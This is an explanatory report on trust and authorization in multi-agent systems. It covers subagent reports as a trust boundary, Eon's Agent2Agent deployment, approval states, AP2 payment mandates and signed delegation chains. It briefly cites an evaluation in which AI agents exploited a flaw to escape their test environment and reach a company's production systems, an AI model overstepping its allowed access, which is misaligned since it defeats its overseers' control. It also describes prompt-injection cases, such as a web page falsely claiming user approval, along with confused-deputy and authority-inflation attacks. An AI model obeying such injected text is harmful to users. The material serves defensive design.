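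### Trust when one company owns every agent

When one operator runs all the agents, the outer trust boundary is where outside material comes in, such as web pages, customers' messages and results from other companies' tools. The agents don't need to negotiate contracts with each other, and the operator can set each agent's permissions.

But outside material can cross that boundary inside a subagent's report. Suppose a subagent researching the chip shortage opens a page with a hidden line stating that the user has approved sending her files to the site. If the subagent repeats this in its report, the lead agent receives the claim from one of its own subagents, without the context that would have marked it as suspect. So there is a second trust boundary between each subagent and the lead agent, even though one company owns both.

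In Claude Code, a subagent's report reaches the lead agent under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval in it carry no authority from the user. Claude Code also scans reports and flags text that imitates its own system messages or mentions certain permission settings. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, and Anthropic warns that it is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can access. Any action the lead agent takes because of a report is still subject to the normal permission checks.

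A lead agent's instructions carry more weight than messages from its subagents. A subagent treats messages from the lead agent that started it as ordinary directions, but it can follow them only within its own permissions. No agent's message can change those permissions or count as the user's approval. If somebody tricks the lead agent into ordering the deletion of a project, a subagent with only file-reading tools can't carry out the order.

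Permissions can still spread further than the user expects. If a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main agent. A user who meant to let one subagent run a command has then also let the main agent run it, and the main agent reads the reports from all the subagents.

A message can be unsafe to act on even when nobody has attacked the system. A coder in the sepsis team could truthfully report that its part was finished and had passed its tests. The manager would be wrong to take eight such reports as proof that the program was safe to use, because none of them would include the number of patients the whole program missed.

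## A company that moved three of its agents behind Agent2Agent

Eon, which runs a cloud data platform, also started with all its agents under one owner but later had to move some out. Rachel Neriya Schifter describes the move in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published in August 2026. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions in plain language about a company's cloud systems, sales records, support tickets and call transcripts. A user might ask a question that needs all four sources, such as which customers complained about backups on a call last month, still have failing backups, and have both an open support ticket and a contract up for renewal.

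Buzz began as a single agent with many tools. Eon later turned it into a router, a lead agent that picks a specialist, hands it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the router, which reaches them with an ordinary function call. Microsoft advises in the documentation for its own agent framework that such calls within one process work well when the agents share an application and a runtime and one team maintains them.

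### Why three agents moved out

Three kinds of specialist didn't fit this arrangement:

| Agent | Why it runs outside Buzz | Who builds it | Would a custom interface have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | It holds production credentials that Buzz shouldn't have, and Eon releases it with the backend | Eon | Yes |
| Eon agent | It manages the definitions behind a company's data, and Eon releases it when the data model changes | Eon | Yes |
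| A customer's own agent | It uses a framework that Eon doesn't run, and Eon never sees its code | The customer | Not in practice |

The triage agent's credentials are a good reason to separate it from Buzz. Buzz reads support tickets and call transcripts, which contain text from outsiders, so a prompt injection could well reach it. If the triage agent runs elsewhere, an injection can still trick Buzz into sending it a bad request, but Buzz can't use the credentials directly.

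Release schedules are a more ordinary reason. If the Eon agent stayed inside Buzz, Eon would have to re-release the whole assistant whenever it changed a definition.

Eon could have written its own interfaces for these two agents. Schifter accepts that this would have worked, though Eon would have had to build and maintain the login, retries, streaming and task tracking for each one. According to Schifter, this approach was impossible for the customer's agent, because Eon can't import a stranger's agent into its own service. The two sides need a contract that neither wrote specifically for the other.

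"Impossible" is a little strong, because Eon could have published its own interface and asked every customer to follow it, as software platforms have long done. But a customer who wanted to use one agent with five products might then have had to support five interfaces, and many customers probably wouldn't have bothered.

Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because a customer can add an agent without Eon releasing any code. Schifter writes that Eon could have built everything else in the protocol on its own, and in a few places effectively did. The endorsement is fairly modest for a post on the blog of the foundation that hosts A2A.

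### From Agent Card to tool description

A customer's administrator adds an agent to Buzz like this:

1. The administrator pastes in the agent's address and credentials.
2. Eon's software fetches the Agent Card and imports the agent's skills, including their example questions.
3. The software generates a tool from the card and names it `ask_` followed by the agent's name.
4. The router's model reads the new tool's description and can choose the tool for the next question.

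The Eon agent's sample card has one skill, "Semantic query", which plans and runs a database query and returns a table or a written answer. One of its examples is "Show failures by account this month". If a user asks which accounts had the most failures in July, the router's model will probably match the question to that example and call a tool named something like `ask_eon_agent`.

The model therefore chooses from a list of tools, and the software behind the chosen tool uses A2A. Developers on either side of the debate over whether to treat agents as tools could cite Eon as support.

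This design gives the author of a card some influence over the router. If the card for a customer's sales agent describes it as able to answer "any question about customers", the router's model might start sending it questions that the Eon agent would answer better.

Eon added a switch called `auto_route` that controls whether the router may pick an agent on its own. With the switch off, users can still reach the agent by naming it. Schifter writes that these two ways of reaching an agent "turned out to be different products". A user who names the sales agent chooses where her question goes, but with automatic routing a model chooses for her, based on a description that the agent's developer wrote. An administrator could leave the switch off while a few colleagues try out a new agent, then turn it on once they trust its answers.

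Eon also checks whether each web address a customer supplies, including the address of the server that issues the agent's tokens, points inside Eon's own network.

Adding an agent without new code also requires compatible protocol versions. Eon was still using A2A 0.3 in August, five months after version 1.0 came out. Its sample card gives the agent's address in the 1.0 format but lists the version as 0.3. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING" in 1.0, so software built only for the old name may not be able to read a newer agent's progress reports. One side has to support both versions.

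### Who decides what "active customer" means

Eon uses both MCP and A2A heavily and chooses between them based on who should interpret the data. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the caller decides what they mean. With A2A, the Eon agent decides which tables to combine and how to define the quantity being asked for, then returns an answer.

Suppose a manager asks how many active customers her company has. A thousand customers have a contract, but only 700 used the product in the past month. If Buzz gets the customer records through MCP, its model has to choose between the two figures. If Buzz asks the Eon agent instead, that agent applies the company's definition and returns one number. This keeps the definition in one place, so twenty specialists don't each create their own. But Buzz then has to accept the number, possibly without having the definition.

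The protocols don't require this division. In a talk summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, Giri Venkatesan of the software company Solace said that MCP lets the system's designer choose whether each agent, a shared layer or a separate decision service interprets the data. An agent can also sit behind an MCP tool, such as the `research_company` tool in *Google A2A Protocol in 2026*, which searches, ranks and summarises sources for the caller. Eon could offer a `count_active_customers` tool through MCP and fix the definition on the server. Eon's dividing line is a sensible way to decide which team maintains a definition, but it doesn't reliably separate the two protocols.

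### Who is asking?

"Active customer" can also legitimately mean different things to different teams and regions, so the Eon agent needs the identity of the person asking. If the sales team counts contracts and the support team counts use, a sales manager should get 1,000 and a support manager 700. If Buzz sends only the question, the Eon agent answers as if Buzz's service account had asked. That answer may use the wrong definition or include data the person asking has no right to see.

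A2A has no standard field for the person behind a request. It leaves authentication of the caller to established web mechanisms, as Lin explains, but here the caller is Buzz, so authentication identifies Buzz rather than the person. A receiving agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, but it still doesn't learn who asked the original question.

Eon puts the missing information in the context identifier, which normally just groups related tasks and messages. Its identifiers have the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`, where ADK is Google's Agent Development Kit. The Eon agent extracts the user and session, then reads the data catalogue with that user's own token, so the answer includes only data the user's role permits.

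This works because Eon owns both the calling and the receiving agents. A customer's agent wouldn't look for a user's name in the identifier, and might reject an identifier it hadn't created. Version 1.0 advises clients not to supply their own context identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them.

An agent also couldn't safely trust such an identifier from an outside caller. The identifier is ordinary text, so anyone could insert the finance director's name, and it doesn't cryptographically prove that she passed on her authority. Her token is better evidence because the catalogue can check it, but Buzz couldn't safely send it to another company's agent.

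Even within one company, the two ends have to use the same format. If Buzz's developers added a region between the user and the session, an Eon agent that hadn't been updated might read the region as the session. Engineers at Microsoft (2026), who faced a similar problem with a coordinator and several specialist agents, required that an update on one side not break the other.

The engineers describe three ways to share conversation context: the specialists can read it from shared storage, the coordinator can include it in each message, or each specialist can keep its own record. Shared storage would give the specialists access to the coordinator's database, which they wanted to avoid. They also wanted the coordinator to control what each specialist sees, because not every agent should have the full conversation. Eon's identifier reveals little of the conversation, since it contains a user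 and a session but none of the earlier messages.

An A2A extension would be a more open solution than a hidden convention. Lukasz proposes one in *Using A2A Extensions for Injecting Session State into ADK Agents*. A customer's agents had worked well together, but they could no longer share their state once the customer deployed them over A2A. With an extension, a caller could see from the Agent Card whether an agent will understand the extra information. An outside agent would still have to implement the extension and would need a reason to believe what the caller said about the user.

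### Checking an answer later

Schifter thinks the biggest gap Eon found is in provenance, the record of where an answer came from. Buzz might report that "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". To check this, a colleague needs to know which seven days it covers, which tables the agent used, and whether a task that failed twice before succeeding counts once. A2A can carry these details, but it has no standard format for them and doesn't require an agent to send them.

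Eon wrote an extension that sends a provenance envelope, `DataContext`, along with the text of the answer. Even the simple introductory example in Stephens, Bu and colleagues' *A2A Extensions* (2025), which adds timestamps to messages and artifacts, would at least let the colleague see when the agent produced the figure.

An answer's provenance also depends on who asked. Suppose the sales manager sends her figure of 1,000 active customers to the support manager, who asks Buzz the same question and gets 700. Both answers are correct, but neither manager can tell why they differ unless each answer includes the definition and the role used to produce it.

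Eon can check the Eon agent's provenance against its own logs or run the query again, but it can't do either with a customer's agent. If that agent doesn't support the extension, Buzz may get only the number.

### The sixty-second gateway

Eon found further problems in production, including a network gateway that cut off requests after 60 seconds, before slower answers were ready. Eon fixed this by streaming its answers, which keeps the connection from going idle.

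Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, has a stricter limit in its own A2A service. Atlassian's *End-to-end testing* warns that its content delivery network, which sits between callers and the agent, can end a request that gets no response within about 30 seconds, and recommends streaming. These limits could affect even a database question that takes a minute and a half, far less than the ferry report's twenty minutes.

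### How widely companies use the two protocols

Even at Eon, A2A handles only a small part of the work. About twenty specialists need no protocol, and two of the three outside cases could have used a custom interface. If other companies' agents are similar, many developers could build large multi-agent systems without A2A.

The A2A Project reported in August that over 150 organisations backed the protocol, the same number the Linux Foundation gave in April. That figure counts declared supporters, which may not send any tasks through A2A. The project also reports that A2A is in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gives no volumes. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, but that doesn't show how many customers use it.

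A count of actual users is much lower. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only 5 of 22 AI firms (23%) used the protocol. This count is more relevant, but the sample is so small that two more users among those firms would raise the share to 32%. The share also depends heavily on which firms are included and what counts as use.

Advertising should be a promising market for A2A, because agents that buy advertising space have to deal with other companies' agents that sell it. But according to Rijo, the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, which sets the industry's technical standards, mainly use MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

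Some developers who like A2A use it without a second agent. In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, Dougherty (2026) writes that A2A "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine, though this is one developer's impression. Dougherty built a program that lets a person talk to an agent through A2A. Many frameworks support the protocol, so a developer can change frameworks without rebuilding the interface. Because of programs like this, a count of A2A messages would include some that had nothing to do with delegation between agents.

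The figures for MCP are far larger, though they measure something else. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems account for an unknown share of these. A company whose test system reinstalls the kit for each of 200 code changes a day would add about 6,000 downloads a month. Anthropic also lists over 950 MCP servers in its directory and says millions of people use them every day, which is better evidence of use than downloads are.

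Applications also often connect to MCP servers without using them. In another talk summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, a Google speaker said that only about 2% of MCP initialization events lead to active tool use. An application may connect to ten servers whenever it starts, in case the user needs one of them, so the figure doesn't mean that people ignore 98% of MCP servers. The July version of MCP has no initialization step, so measuring its use will require counting something else, preferably tool calls.

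## Asking a person for permission during a delegated task

Eon put its production credentials in a separate agent so that Buzz couldn't use them directly. The separate agent can still do damage with them, so a company may also want a person to approve the riskiest actions. But people may not know which actions a job needs until an agent is halfway through it.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, published in August 2026, describes such a case. (AGNTCY is a project that builds open infrastructure for identifying and finding agents.) An on-call engineer tells a lead agent to find out why checkout has become slow and fix it if that's safe. The lead agent gives the job to a specialist agent, which reads the logs and finds that restarting the `payments-api` service would fix the problem. The specialist has a tool for restarting services, but the company's rules require approval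 before anyone uses it in production.

### From the specialist to the engineer and back

A2A has a task state for this situation, called authorization required. The restart request would travel like this:

1. The specialist moves its task to the authorization-required state, with the message "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval."
2. The lead agent is working on a task of its own for the engineer. It moves that task to the same state and explains what it needs.
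3. The engineer reads the request and approves the restart.
4. The specialist receives the authorization, restarts the service and completes its task. The lead agent then completes the engineer's task.

If there were five agents between the engineer and the restart, each could pause its own task in the same way.

Under the A2A specification, an agent that wants authorization from its caller must track the work as a task and change the task's state, and it should normally explain what it needs. The caller can then supply the authorization itself, ask another person, agent or service for it, or send a message to correct or refuse the request. For example, the engineer could reply that the restart has to wait until 2 a.m., and the specialist should be able to receive that message while its task is paused.

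A2A doesn't require a person to make the decision. If the lead agent already has the authority to approve restarts, it can approve this one without telling the engineer. A company that wants a person to decide must not give the lead agent that authority.

The engineer also depends on what the agents tell her. The lead agent writes its own explanation when it pauses its task, so it could shorten "restart payments-api in production" to "restart a service". Even the specialist's original message leaves out why a restart would help and what would happen to payments in progress.

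The authorization usually returns by a different route. The specification recommends that the specialist receive any credential directly over a secure channel, because every agent that relays a credential could read it and perhaps use it. If agents do pass credentials in their messages, it recommends making each credential usable only by the agent that asked for it and encrypting any sensitive contents.

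This protects the credential, but the lead agent may not know that the task has resumed. The specialist may continue as soon as it has the credential, without waiting for a message from the lead agent. If the engineer approves the restart at 14:25 and the specialist finishes a minute later, a lead agent that isn't following the task could still be reporting at 14:40 that the restart needs approval.

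The same state also covers missing credentials. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, documents a policy that returns this state when a request lacks a second access token. The state is probably older than version 1.0 of A2A, although AGNTCY says that version added it, because MuleSoft's example spells it `auth-required`, in the style of earlier versions.

### What the engineer has approved

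When the engineer clicks "approve", she might be allowing one restart or as many as the specialist needs. Her approval might last five minutes or until the task ends, and she might or might not be able to withdraw it. A2A standardises when an agent asks and how the request is passed up, but not these terms of approval.

AGNTCY quotes a passage from the specification's working draft that leaves them to the agent's own software, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension. Version 1.0 does not contain this passage.

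The draft also forbids agents to treat the change of state as permission. The state records only that the specialist has asked. If the engineer replies "How long will it take?", the specialist still has no approval. The specialist also cannot assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task. If the service slows down again twenty minutes after the restart, the specialist would normally have to ask again.

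AGNTCY proposes a "task authorization profile" to fill the gap. This would be a signed permission that names who approved what, for which agent and task. Its sample contains:

| Part of the permission | In the restart example |
|---|---|
| Approver | Alex, the engineer |
| Agents acting for the approver | The specialist, on behalf of the lead agent |
| Task | The identifier of the paused task |
| Action and resource | Restart `payments-api` through one tool server |
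| Key | A fingerprint of the key that the user of the permission must hold |
| Expiry | Thirty minutes after the task paused |

The sample doesn't include the engineer's original instruction, "fix it if that's safe." AGNTCY argues that a person should see both the objective and the requested action, because neither is enough on its own to judge the request. But the tool server can't check a restart against an instruction written in ordinary prose. The engineer has to judge whether the restart is safe, and the permission can record only that decision.

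Other groups are working on the same gap. A June 2026 draft at the IETF (2026), which standardises internet protocols, describes how a service could require approval for one specific operation from a user, a manager or another authority, even if the caller already has a valid token. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) uses verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) argues that these credentials would let agents prove qualifications or regulatory status certified by third parties. Such proof would help a company decide whether to trust the specialist, but it wouldn't show that the engineer had approved this restart.

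### An A2A message has no operation to name

AGNTCY's software lets administrators write access rules that allow or deny tools by name, such as `gmail_find_email`. A rule can also have a "Needs Approval" flag, which stops the call and sends a notification to a person's registered device.

An MCP server can enforce such a rule because every tool call includes the tool's name. The server applies the rule on each call, so if an administrator bans restarts, the ban can take effect on the next call without waiting for the agent's token to expire.

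An A2A message does not specify an operation, so the receiving agent must infer what the caller wants from the content. The Agent Card lists skills and can state which permissions each one requires, but a request has no field for the chosen skill. Access-control software between the lead agent and the specialist would receive only a sentence such as "Find out why checkout is slow and fix it". It would have to guess whether that request includes a restart before it could apply a rule about restarts.

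AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. Its sample message contains "Restart payments-api in production", the skill `restart-service`, the action `restart` and the resource `service:payments-api`. The specialist's software could then check the declaration against its access rules before any tool call, and refuse work that the lead agent isn't allowed to request.

The declaration comes from the caller, so it may only narrow what the caller could already do:

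$$\text{allowed operations} = \text{caller's permissions} \cap \text{declared operations}$$

For instance, suppose the lead agent may read logs and restart services, and it declares "read logs" and "delete database". The specialist may then only read logs for it. If the specialist treated the declaration as a grant of authority, the lead agent could get a database deleted just by declaring that permission, and the specialist would be a confused deputy. Narrowing doesn't replace the other checks, so a declared restart would still need approval.

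The sample message doesn't fit the engineer's case well because it lists the restart from the beginning, whereas in AGNTCY's story the lead agent hands over the job before anyone has found the cause. The lead agent could declare only diagnostic work, but then the specialist would have to pause or refuse when a repair required a restart. The lead agent could also declare every repair that might be necessary, but a list that long would exclude very little. Declarations are probably more useful for jobs with a known purpose, such as producing a sales report, where a restart would clearly be out of place.

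They also rely on the receiving agent. An agent that doesn't support the extension ignores the declaration. Even an agent that supports it has to infer from the message whether the work matches, and a model could get this wrong. The check at the tool server would therefore still matter.

### What works today

AGNTCY divides its example into nine steps and says which of them existing software can perform:

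| Step | What happens | Works today, according to AGNTCY? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer delegates the job, and the lead agent opens a task | Yes |
| 2 | The lead agent finds the specialist and verifies who published it | Yes |
| 3 | The lead agent sends the job with a declared operation | Only without the declaration |
| 4 | The specialist reads logs, and the tool server checks each call | Yes |
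| 5 | The restart tool needs approval, so the specialist pauses its task | No, the approval rule isn't connected to A2A's state |
| 6 | The lead agent pauses its own task and asks the engineer | No, for the same reason |
| 7 | The engineer approves, and an issuer creates a permission for this restart | No, the permission has no agreed format |
| 8 | The tool server checks the permission and its own rules, then restarts the service | Yes |
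| 9 | The task ends, and so does the permission | Yes |

The last two answers seem too favorable. A tool server can recheck its own rules today, but AGNTCY's software doesn't yet issue the permission that the server would check and that would end with the task.

However, steps 5 and 6 are closer to working than they appear in the table. A2A already lets both agents pause their tasks, and AGNTCY's software already asks people for approval. A developer could connect these features for one company's agents, but there is no connection yet that other companies' agents would also understand.

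Until then, a company can use the notification on its own. It shows the calling agent, the agent or service being called, and the tool, but not the engineer's original objective. It holds the call open only for a short time, so an engineer who is driving might miss it, whereas an A2A task could stay paused until she arrives.

AGNTCY has an interest in this, since it offers identity software that the missing parts would build on. To support the proposal, it cites an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is a good reason to limit what each agent can reach, but a weaker reason for approval requests, because an agent that escapes through a security flaw doesn't have to call the tool that would ask for permission.

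### Permission signed in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases by agents. It lets a person give permission before the agent starts, by signing limits that other companies can check. Developers can use AP2 as an extension to A2A.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. It added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent. At the same time, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance's authentication and payments working groups are taking over its standardisation.

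AP2 calls its signed permissions "mandates". A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may spend. Either kind can be open, which sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which authorises one particular purchase.

Suppose a buyer asks her agent for a pair of running shoes. If she is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs its exact contents. She then sees the cart on a consent screen, which AP2 calls a trusted surface and which must run on ordinary code without a language model. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs the two closed mandates. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's signed cart. If the agent later swapped the shoes for a more expensive pair, the hash would no longer match.

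If she wants the agent to wait for a lower price, she won't be there to see the cart. She signs open mandates instead, which also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key and presents them together with her open ones. The two kinds of purchase compare like this:

| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What does the buyer approve? | The exact cart and payment | Limits on both |
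| When does she approve it? | After the merchant signs the cart | Before the agent starts shopping |
| Who signs the closed mandates? | The buyer, through the consent screen | The agent |
| What do the merchant and payment companies check? | Her signature and the match with the cart | Also whether the purchase stays within her limits |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry out all these checks, so a persuasive message can't get a merchant's model to accept a purchase outside the limits. The merchant doesn't need the payment mandate, so it needn't learn the most she would pay. However, AP2 allows one company to take on several of the roles, so a merchant that also has another role could still learn it.

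In some cases, AP2's *Flow Examples* allows the company that provides the agent to sign in the buyer's place, with its own key, after getting the buyer's consent. The merchant then has to trust that company to have shown the buyer the right screen.

The mandates and receipts give everyone evidence in a dispute, but AP2 doesn't determine who pays. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is also developing a framework that would let merchants, banks and card networks see what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

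### What a mandate can foresee

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes standard limits on items, quantities, merchants, amounts, payment methods, dates and repeat purchases. In one example, the cart must contain a pair of socks and one pair of shoes, either red or blue. A cart with the socks and the red shoes passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes fails.

Other wishes are harder to express as limits. The documentation gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but no standard limit covers "close to the main stage". The agent could turn the phrase into a list of acceptable ticket types for the buyer to approve. Otherwise, somebody would have to define a new kind of limit and a way to check it.

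A purchase can also satisfy every limit and still be one she would have refused. If the mandate specifies the shoes, the shop and a maximum of $100, the agent could buy them for $95 in a sale that doesn't allow returns. If she had been present, she might have noticed the returns policy.

The duration of a mandate creates a similar problem. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the job allows. The documentation's sample mandate, for a $199 pair of limited-edition shoes, lasts one hour, and the agent uses it after 19 seconds. An agent waiting for a price to drop might need a mandate that lasts three months, and the user may have bought shoes elsewhere by then.

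In AP2, if the merchant or the company providing the payment credential can't tell whether a purchase meets the buyer's limits, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the buyer then approves the exact cart herself. This is sensible for purchases that can wait, such as shoes, but for concert tickets that sell out in two minutes, needing her approval could defeat the purpose of signing in advance.

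The current version also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the woman going to Lisbon signs a mandate for her assistant, the mandate contains the assistant's key, so the travel agency's agent can't sign purchases under it. The agency's agent could find the hotel, but the assistant would have to buy the room.

### Interrupting people or planning ahead

A person who is asked for approval during a task can consider facts that nobody had at the start. The engineer might know that a batch of refunds is running and ask the specialist to wait ten minutes. A rule written in advance would probably not cover that situation.

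But each approval takes somebody's time and delays the job. If a company's agents pause 60 times a day and each decision takes two minutes, people spend two hours a day on approvals. As with the weather lookups, too many prompts may also lead people to approve requests without reading them.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) proposes that the agent work out all the permissions a workflow needs and request them together, so the user consents once. For a workflow with five known steps, this could replace five prompts with one. In the restart case, the agent would have to request the right to restart `payments-api` before it knew whether a restart was needed. If the cause turned out to be a full disk, the agent would hold a dangerous permission it didn't need.

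Advance approval suits purchases fairly well because an item, a seller and a price describe most of what matters. AP2's *Agent Authorization* suggests that this approach could eventually cover other actions. The engineer could sign a mandate that allows one restart of `payments-api` between midnight and 6 a.m., and a tool server could easily check it. A condition such as "only if no important payments are in progress" would be much harder to check, unless the company had already defined which payments are important and connected the server to that data.

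For the restart, using both would probably be best. The engineer could approve log reading and other harmless steps in advance, and perhaps a restart in the test environment, while production restarts still wait for her approval. If she approves the same restart every week under the same conditions, she can write those conditions down and sign them in advance too.

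## Passing authority along a chain of agents

A person's approval is harder to check when the agent that receives it passes the work on instead of doing it itself. Suppose agent A gives a job to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C. C can authenticate B, which sent the request, but can't tell from that whether the request stays within what A allowed. The hotel's MCP server had this problem when it couldn't check a 900-euro suite against the traveller's budget.

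A2A doesn't give C this information, because B's request to C is a new request with B as the caller. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that C can't see who started the chain or which agents came before B. A service that issues credentials in the middle of a task has the same problem, and must decide whether to issue them without knowing whose task it is. The analysis recommends a signed token that carries the originator and the whole chain. Eon's context identifier carried the user's name, but it was unsigned and passed only between agents that Eon owned.

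### A medical claim that passes through four parties

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested ways to give the last agent in a chain this information. They work at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Their example is a medical reimbursement:

1. A reimbursement client starts the claim.
2. The patient's agent writes an authorization, which sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action.
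3. The hospital's agent validates the claim and passes it on.
4. The insurer's agent decides whether to approve it.

The insurer's agent is in C's position. It can see that the hospital's agent sent the claim, but it also needs to know what the patient's agent authorised. The medical data were synthetic, and all four parties knew the route in advance.

The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each of which adds a layer of protection to the one before:

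| Configuration | Added layer | What the layer lets a receiver check | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | Nothing beyond the ordinary A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Caller context | Who the direct caller is, and which claim it is handling | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of inherited authority | The terms of the authorization and the route it took | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
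| C3 | A signature on each request | That the caller sent exactly this request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

Caller context is a signed statement about the agent making the current call. For example, the hospital's agent states which claim, patient and coverage it is handling, whether it has validated the claim, and who sent it the claim. The statement identifies the hospital's agent but doesn't prove what the patient's agent authorised.

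The second layer is a record that travels along the whole chain. It contains a hash of the authorization, the ordered list of participants, an expiry time and a number that works only once. If somebody changes the amount from 120 to 200 euros, the hash no longer matches. An HMAC, a short code calculated from the record and a secret key, protects the record itself. Anyone with the key can both check the code and create a new one. In the experiment, every component that created or checked these records used the same key.

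With the third layer, each agent uses a private key to sign its own request, including the text, the intended receiver and the attached records. Vendors sign Agent Cards the same way. The matching public key can check signatures but, unlike the shared key, can't create them.

The insurer's agent needs both the authorization passed down from the patient's agent and the hospital agent's signature. The signature doesn't prove that the patient's agent agreed to the claim, and someone who stole a genuine authorization could present it.

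Preventing reuse also takes two protections. Each request has a single-use number, so an eavesdropper can't capture the hospital's request and send it again. But the hospital's agent could put an old authorization inside a new, properly signed request and claim the same 120 euros twice, so the authorization has its own single-use number. The insurer's agent marks that number as used only after the whole claim has passed its checks, so a claim with a typing error doesn't use up the authorization. The prototype keeps both lists of used numbers in memory and loses them when it restarts, so a thief could then reuse an authorization that hadn't expired.

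### What the checks stopped

The agents reject a claim if any required check fails, and don't pass it on. Of 15 attack conditions, they rejected 14:

| Attack | Conditions | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| False sender, or altered text, caller context or evidence | 4 | The signature on the request |
| Altered amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or action | 5 | The hash of the authorization |
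| Unexpected agent on the route, or wrong final recipient | 2 | The check of the route |
| Reused request | 1 | The request's single-use number |
| Reused authorization | 1 | The authorization's single-use number |
| Expired evidence | 1 | The expiry time |
| Widened scope | 1 | Nothing |

The agents also accepted all 400 normal runs, 100 in each configuration. The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the agents rejected all 500. The repeats add little evidence, because the same attack on the same deterministic code should always produce the same result. Donno and colleagues warn that the figure isn't an estimate of how often the system would stop other attacks.

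The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, and one run in twenty took longer than 13.2 milliseconds. These times exclude network delay. An agent's call to a language model often takes a second or more, so speed is a poor reason to skip the checks.

### A valid path with too much authority

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added the permission `approve_reimbursement` to the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent. The route-checking software accepted the change because it checks only the order of the participants and the final recipient. The researchers tested this software in isolation. In the complete system, an outsider without the secret key couldn't have made the change.

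The missing rule is attenuation. If $S_i$ is the set of things an agent may do after handover $i$, then every handover should satisfy

$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i.$$

Suppose the patient's agent authorises any payment up to 120 euros, and the hospital's agent passes on authority for any payment up to 9,000 euros. The authority still follows the correct route from patient to hospital to insurer. But the second set of payments isn't a subset of the first, since a 5,000-euro payment, for example, is only in the second. A check of the route can't detect this because it doesn't compare the two sets.

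A system can also enforce the rule by calculating the overlap. In Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, an agent's effective authority is the intersection of all the unexpired authority along its chain:

$$S_{\text{effective}} = S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n.$$

With limits of 120 and 9,000 euros, the intersection is 120, so the hospital's wider grant has no effect.

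### From 120 to 9,000 euros

The second failure came from a separate experiment, in which a legitimate participant was dishonest. The hospital's agent had its own private key and also the shared key for the inherited evidence. It did the following:

1. It changed the maximum amount from 120 to 9,000 euros.
2. It calculated a new hash for the changed authorization.
3. It added its own legitimate entry to the route and used the shared key to calculate a new HMAC.
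4. It wrote a new caller context and signed the request with its own key.

The insurer's agent accepted the claim at every check. As designed, the HMAC proved that someone with the shared key had produced the record, but the insurer needed to know whether it was the patient's agent.

Comparing the scopes wouldn't reliably have prevented this, because the hospital's agent could also have rewritten the original limit. The insurer's agent would then have compared 9,000 with 9,000. A secure chain needs both a tamper-proof original limit and a check that compares later scopes with it.

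### Tokens that each agent can only narrow

The Agent Identity Protocol combines the two in a capability token, a credential that carries the authority to do particular things. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token made of blocks. The person or system that starts the job signs the first block, and each agent that delegates adds another, signed with its own private key. A new block can only narrow the authority in the blocks before it. In one of the paper's examples:

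| Block | Signer | Recipient | Tools | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whoever starts the job | Lead agent | All | $5.00 |
| 1 | Lead agent | Research agent | Search and browsing | $0.50 |
| 2 | Research agent | Short-lived subagent | Search | $0.10 |

When the subagent finishes, it can add a block recording that it spent $0.03. If it tried to give another agent a budget of $1, verification would fail.

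In the reimbursement case, the patient's agent could sign a first block with a limit of 120 euros. The hospital's agent could add a block lowering the limit to 80 euros, but a block raising it to 9,000 euros would fail verification. The hospital's agent also couldn't change the first block, because it doesn't have the private key used to sign that block. The insurer's agent could check the whole chain with public keys, which can't be used to forge blocks.

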